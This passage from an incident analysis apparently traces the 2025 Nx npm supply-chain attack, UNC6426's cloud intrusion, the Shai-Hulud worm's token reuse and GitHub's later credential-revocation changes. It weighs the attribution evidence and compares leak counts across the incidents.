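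The group copied files from the company's cloud storage and destroyed production servers and databases. It also renamed all the company's internal GitHub repositories to s1ngularity-repository- followed by random characters and made them public. The company detected the intrusion three days after the infection and quickly shut the group out. Google's account mentions no ransom demand.

UNC6426 got an Amazon key through the GitHub token, so it did not need to find one in the stolen data. GitGuardian's and Wiz's counts of leaked cloud keys therefore understate how many companies' cloud systems were at risk.

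Google gave only relative dates for the break-in, but the repository's name helps establish the calendar dates. Wiz traced s1ngularity-repository-1 to two versions of Nx, both published at 00:37 UTC on 27 August, and the AI prompt that Google quotes matches the one in those versions. Nx Console fetched the newest version of Nx, so the infection probably happened before npm removed the malicious versions at 02:44. UNC6426 would then have begun its search on 29 August and published the repositories on 30 August, or a day earlier in American time zones.

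Either date is after 02:00 UTC on 29 August, when Wiz says the second wave ended. Wiz's count kept rising after that, and later publications like this one may account for part of the increase.

GitHub's mass revocation of tokens leaked in the public uploads, between the evenings of 29 and 30 August, may not have helped this company. By then UNC6426 probably had the service account's credentials, which it had found in the company's build system, and GitHub had no obvious reason to revoke those.

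### Who ran the second wave

Google attributes the intrusion at this company to UNC6426, but the compromise of Nx only to an "unknown threat group". The main text of Google's account says the unknown group was the first to use the developer's token, while the diagram says it was UNC6426.

If the text is right, the people who compromised Nx were trying out stolen tokens themselves within hours, and UNC6426 either received this one from them or found it separately. If the diagram is right, UNC6426 had the token on the first day. That would not show how UNC6426 got it, because anyone could have copied the token from the public repository before GitHub's takedown.

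The new repository names follow the same pattern, which is the best evidence that UNC6426 ran the second wave. But the pattern was already visible on thousands of public repositories when UNC6426 used it, and such patterns are easy to imitate. UpGuard's *Identifying Companies Affected by the Shai-Hulud NPM Supply Chain Attack* (2025) describes a user who copied a later attack's repository name, description, file name and double Base64 encoding to post a file that decoded to a link to a Rick Astley video.

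The timing also doesn't establish whether UNC6426 ran the second wave. If it did, it left this company's repositories private while publishing those of hundreds of other accounts, perhaps to avoid alerting the company while it still had access. Or the developer may have lacked admin rights to the repositories, so the group could publish them only after taking over the service account. The dates would fit equally well if a separate group had copied the second wave.

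Technical traces would be stronger evidence, but Google did not say whether UNC6426 used Tor or the second wave's Python script to publish this company's repositories.

UNC6426 is therefore a plausible suspect for the second wave, and the only one Google or Wiz has named. The case does not show that UNC6426 compromised Nx, or that other companies whose repositories became public also had intruders in their cloud systems. Wiz wrote of "an attacker" throughout, but this seems to be shorthand rather than a finding that one person or group did everything.

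### Leaked tokens and the Shai-Hulud worm

When Wiz checked after the second wave, almost 100 of the stolen npm tokens still worked despite the mass revocation by GitHub, which owns the npm registry. Anyone holding an npm token with publishing rights can release a malicious version of its owner's packages, as the attacker had done with Nx.

On 15 September 2025, malicious versions of @ctrl/tinycolor and about 150 other npm packages began to spread. They contained a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which became known as Shai-Hulud after the name it gave the repositories it created. Whenever it found an npm token on a machine, it published infected versions of the packages the token gave access to.

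The worm needed stolen credentials to infect its first packages. Wiz concluded that these came from the Nx theft, because several known victims of that theft maintained packages that were among the first infected. Later infections are weaker evidence of this link, since the worm could have used tokens it had found itself. The overlap could still be partly coincidence, because many people who publish npm packages also use Nx, and Wiz did not say how many victims appeared in both attacks.

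Accounts also differ on which tokens the attacker reused. Wiz pointed to stolen GitHub tokens. According to an infographic on ramimac.me, the attacker used leaked npm tokens and is suspected of having used leaked GitHub tokens to get more of them. That is feasible, because projects often keep an npm token in their GitHub workflow secrets, where the attacker had found Nx's. But only about 5% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked after 30 August, so the attacker would probably have had to collect the npm tokens before then and keep them for two weeks.

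Some reports went further and blamed the same group for both attacks. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025) mentions a belief that one group was responsible, but does not say who held it or why. Its supporting detail is that the worm's operators used tokens that victims had failed to replace after the Nx attack. This is evidence that the tokens were reused, but weak evidence of who reused them, because they had been public for hours.

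Both attacks also published double-encoded data in the victims' own GitHub accounts, exposed private repositories and used webhook.site. But security companies had described the Nx attack in detail by early September, so a different attacker could have copied it. The Nx attacker also apparently took care to avoid webhook.site's limit on records, while the worm's operator hit it, which counts slightly against a single group. The tokens were therefore probably reused, but it remains unproven that one group carried out both attacks.

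### Private repositories with the suffix "-migration"

Shai-Hulud also made private repositories public, adding "-migration" to their names and giving them the description "Shai-Hulud Migration". According to Wiz, it copied an organization's private repositories into a user's personal account and made the copies public. UpGuard, which studied GitHub's public activity records, thought the worm had generally renamed existing repositories instead. A copy that started out private and then became public could look the same as a renamed original in those records, which may explain the disagreement.

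Copying a private repository requires only permission to read the code and to create repositories in the user's own account, whereas the Nx attacker's method required admin rights to the original. If Wiz is right, a token belonging to a developer with the lowest role could have exposed everything that developer could read, and restricting changes to the original's visibility would not have prevented it.

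UpGuard found 207 affected repositories belonging to 37 users, and 175 of them had the "Migration" description. It also cited other researchers who had seen over 700 repositories early in the attack. Counts from an archive of GitHub activity are therefore not always higher than counts from a search, although GitGuardian's may have been for the Nx attack's second wave.

### Stolen data in public repositories again

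A new version of Shai-Hulud broke out on 24 November 2025. The September version had sent secrets from GitHub workflows to webhook.site, but the new one put everything in public GitHub repositories, as the Nx malware had done, but on a far larger scale than Nx. GitGuardian analysed all three leaks, so its figures are the easiest to compare.

| GitGuardian's count | Nx, first wave | Shai-Hulud, September | Shai-Hulud, November |
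|---|---|---|---|
| Public uploads | 1,346 repositories | 44 files | 20,649 repositories |
| Secrets | 2,349 | 278 | 33,185 |
| Secrets that still worked | over 1,100 | 37 | 3,760 |

GitGuardian noted that half of the 278 secrets in the September total were temporary GitHub tokens that expire when a build job ends, and that 188 came from the workflows, not the uploaded files. The share of working secrets in November may have been low partly because many victims, GitGuardian believed, had cancelled their credentials before it could test them.

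The Nx script uploaded nothing if it found no usable GitHub token. When the November malware had no token, it searched GitHub for an earlier victim's upload, took a token from it and published the new data from that person's account. Repositories therefore often contained secrets stolen from someone other than their owner, so counting owners gives a much less accurate estimate of the number of victims than it did for the Nx attack.

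This trick worked only because tokens that were already public remained valid. When GitGuardian tested credentials from the November leak, 685 GitHub personal access tokens and 386 GitHub OAuth tokens still worked. GitGuardian did not trace the start of the November outbreak to credentials stolen in the Nx attack.

### What GitHub changed

At the time of the Nx attack, GitHub's public revocation service covered only personal access tokens. In March 2026, GitHub extended it to OAuth tokens and the tokens that GitHub Apps use when acting for a user.

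If the leak had happened a year earlier, Wiz or GitGuardian could themselves have disabled most of the leaked GitHub tokens. Two requests to the service for disabling tokens would have covered all 1,700 affected users, and it accepts 60 an hour. A researcher who reported the tokens on the morning of 28 August could have prevented much of the second wave, which began that afternoon.

GitHub's emails to the tokens' owners would also have alerted many developers who did not know the malware had run on their machines, but their employers might still not have heard about it.

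When someone reports another person's token, GitHub cancels it and cannot reactivate it, so any software that relies on it stops working until the owner creates a new one. GitHub expressly allows people to report tokens that are not theirs in its notice, but a researcher might still hesitate to disrupt the software of more than a thousand strangers.

The extended service would not have covered everything in the leak either, because it does not accept npm tokens or cloud keys. It might have protected the company that UNC6426 attacked, since the group began its search two days after the infection. But by then, whoever had used the token on the first day might already have found another way in.

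GitHub also gave companies more control over their members' credentials. In February 2026, it introduced emergency tools for withdrawing credentials across an enterprise (GitHub, 2026), and in June it let enterprise owners do the same for a single user (GitHub, 2026). Since August, according to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026), administrators have been able to withdraw just one type of credential, and organizations have had the same bulk tools as enterprises. After a theft like the one in the Nx attack, a company could now cancel its developers' OAuth tokens without cutting off their SSH keys.

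These tools protect developers less if they use a personal GitHub account at work. According to the February announcement, a company can delete tokens only from accounts it manages. For other accounts, it can withdraw a token's single sign-on authorization, which blocks the token from company repositories. The token still works elsewhere, so a thief could keep using it on the developer's own repositories.

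### Attacks on GitHub users in 2026

In May 2026, an attacker stole code from GitHub's own repositories through Nx Console, a code editor extension. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) reports that a malicious extension compromised an employee's device, and that the attacker's claim to have taken about 3,800 internal repositories broadly fits the evidence. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) identifies the extension as version 18.95.0 of Nx Console. This version was itself malicious, unlike the genuine extension that had installed a malicious version of Nx in 2025. The breach had a separate origin from the 2025 attack. The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) traces it to an Nx developer whose system attackers had hacked after a recent attack on TanStack,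 another software project.

On 10 November 2026, an attacker used stolen credentials for 4,837 GitHub accounts to begin a campaign known as wfx-loot. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports that the attacker tested access to 61,764 repositories and ran a program that steals secrets in at least 1,806. Zorz (2026) reports in *Check your GitHub repos* that the program sent the secrets directly to the attacker's servers, so outsiders could not identify victims by collecting the secrets from public repositories, as Wiz had done after the Nx attack. StepSecurity found in *WFX Phantom* that some of the tokens belonged to the GitHub app of Fly.io, a hosting company, but could not establish how the attacker had obtained them. None of the three reports links the stolen credentials to the tokens leaked in August 2025.
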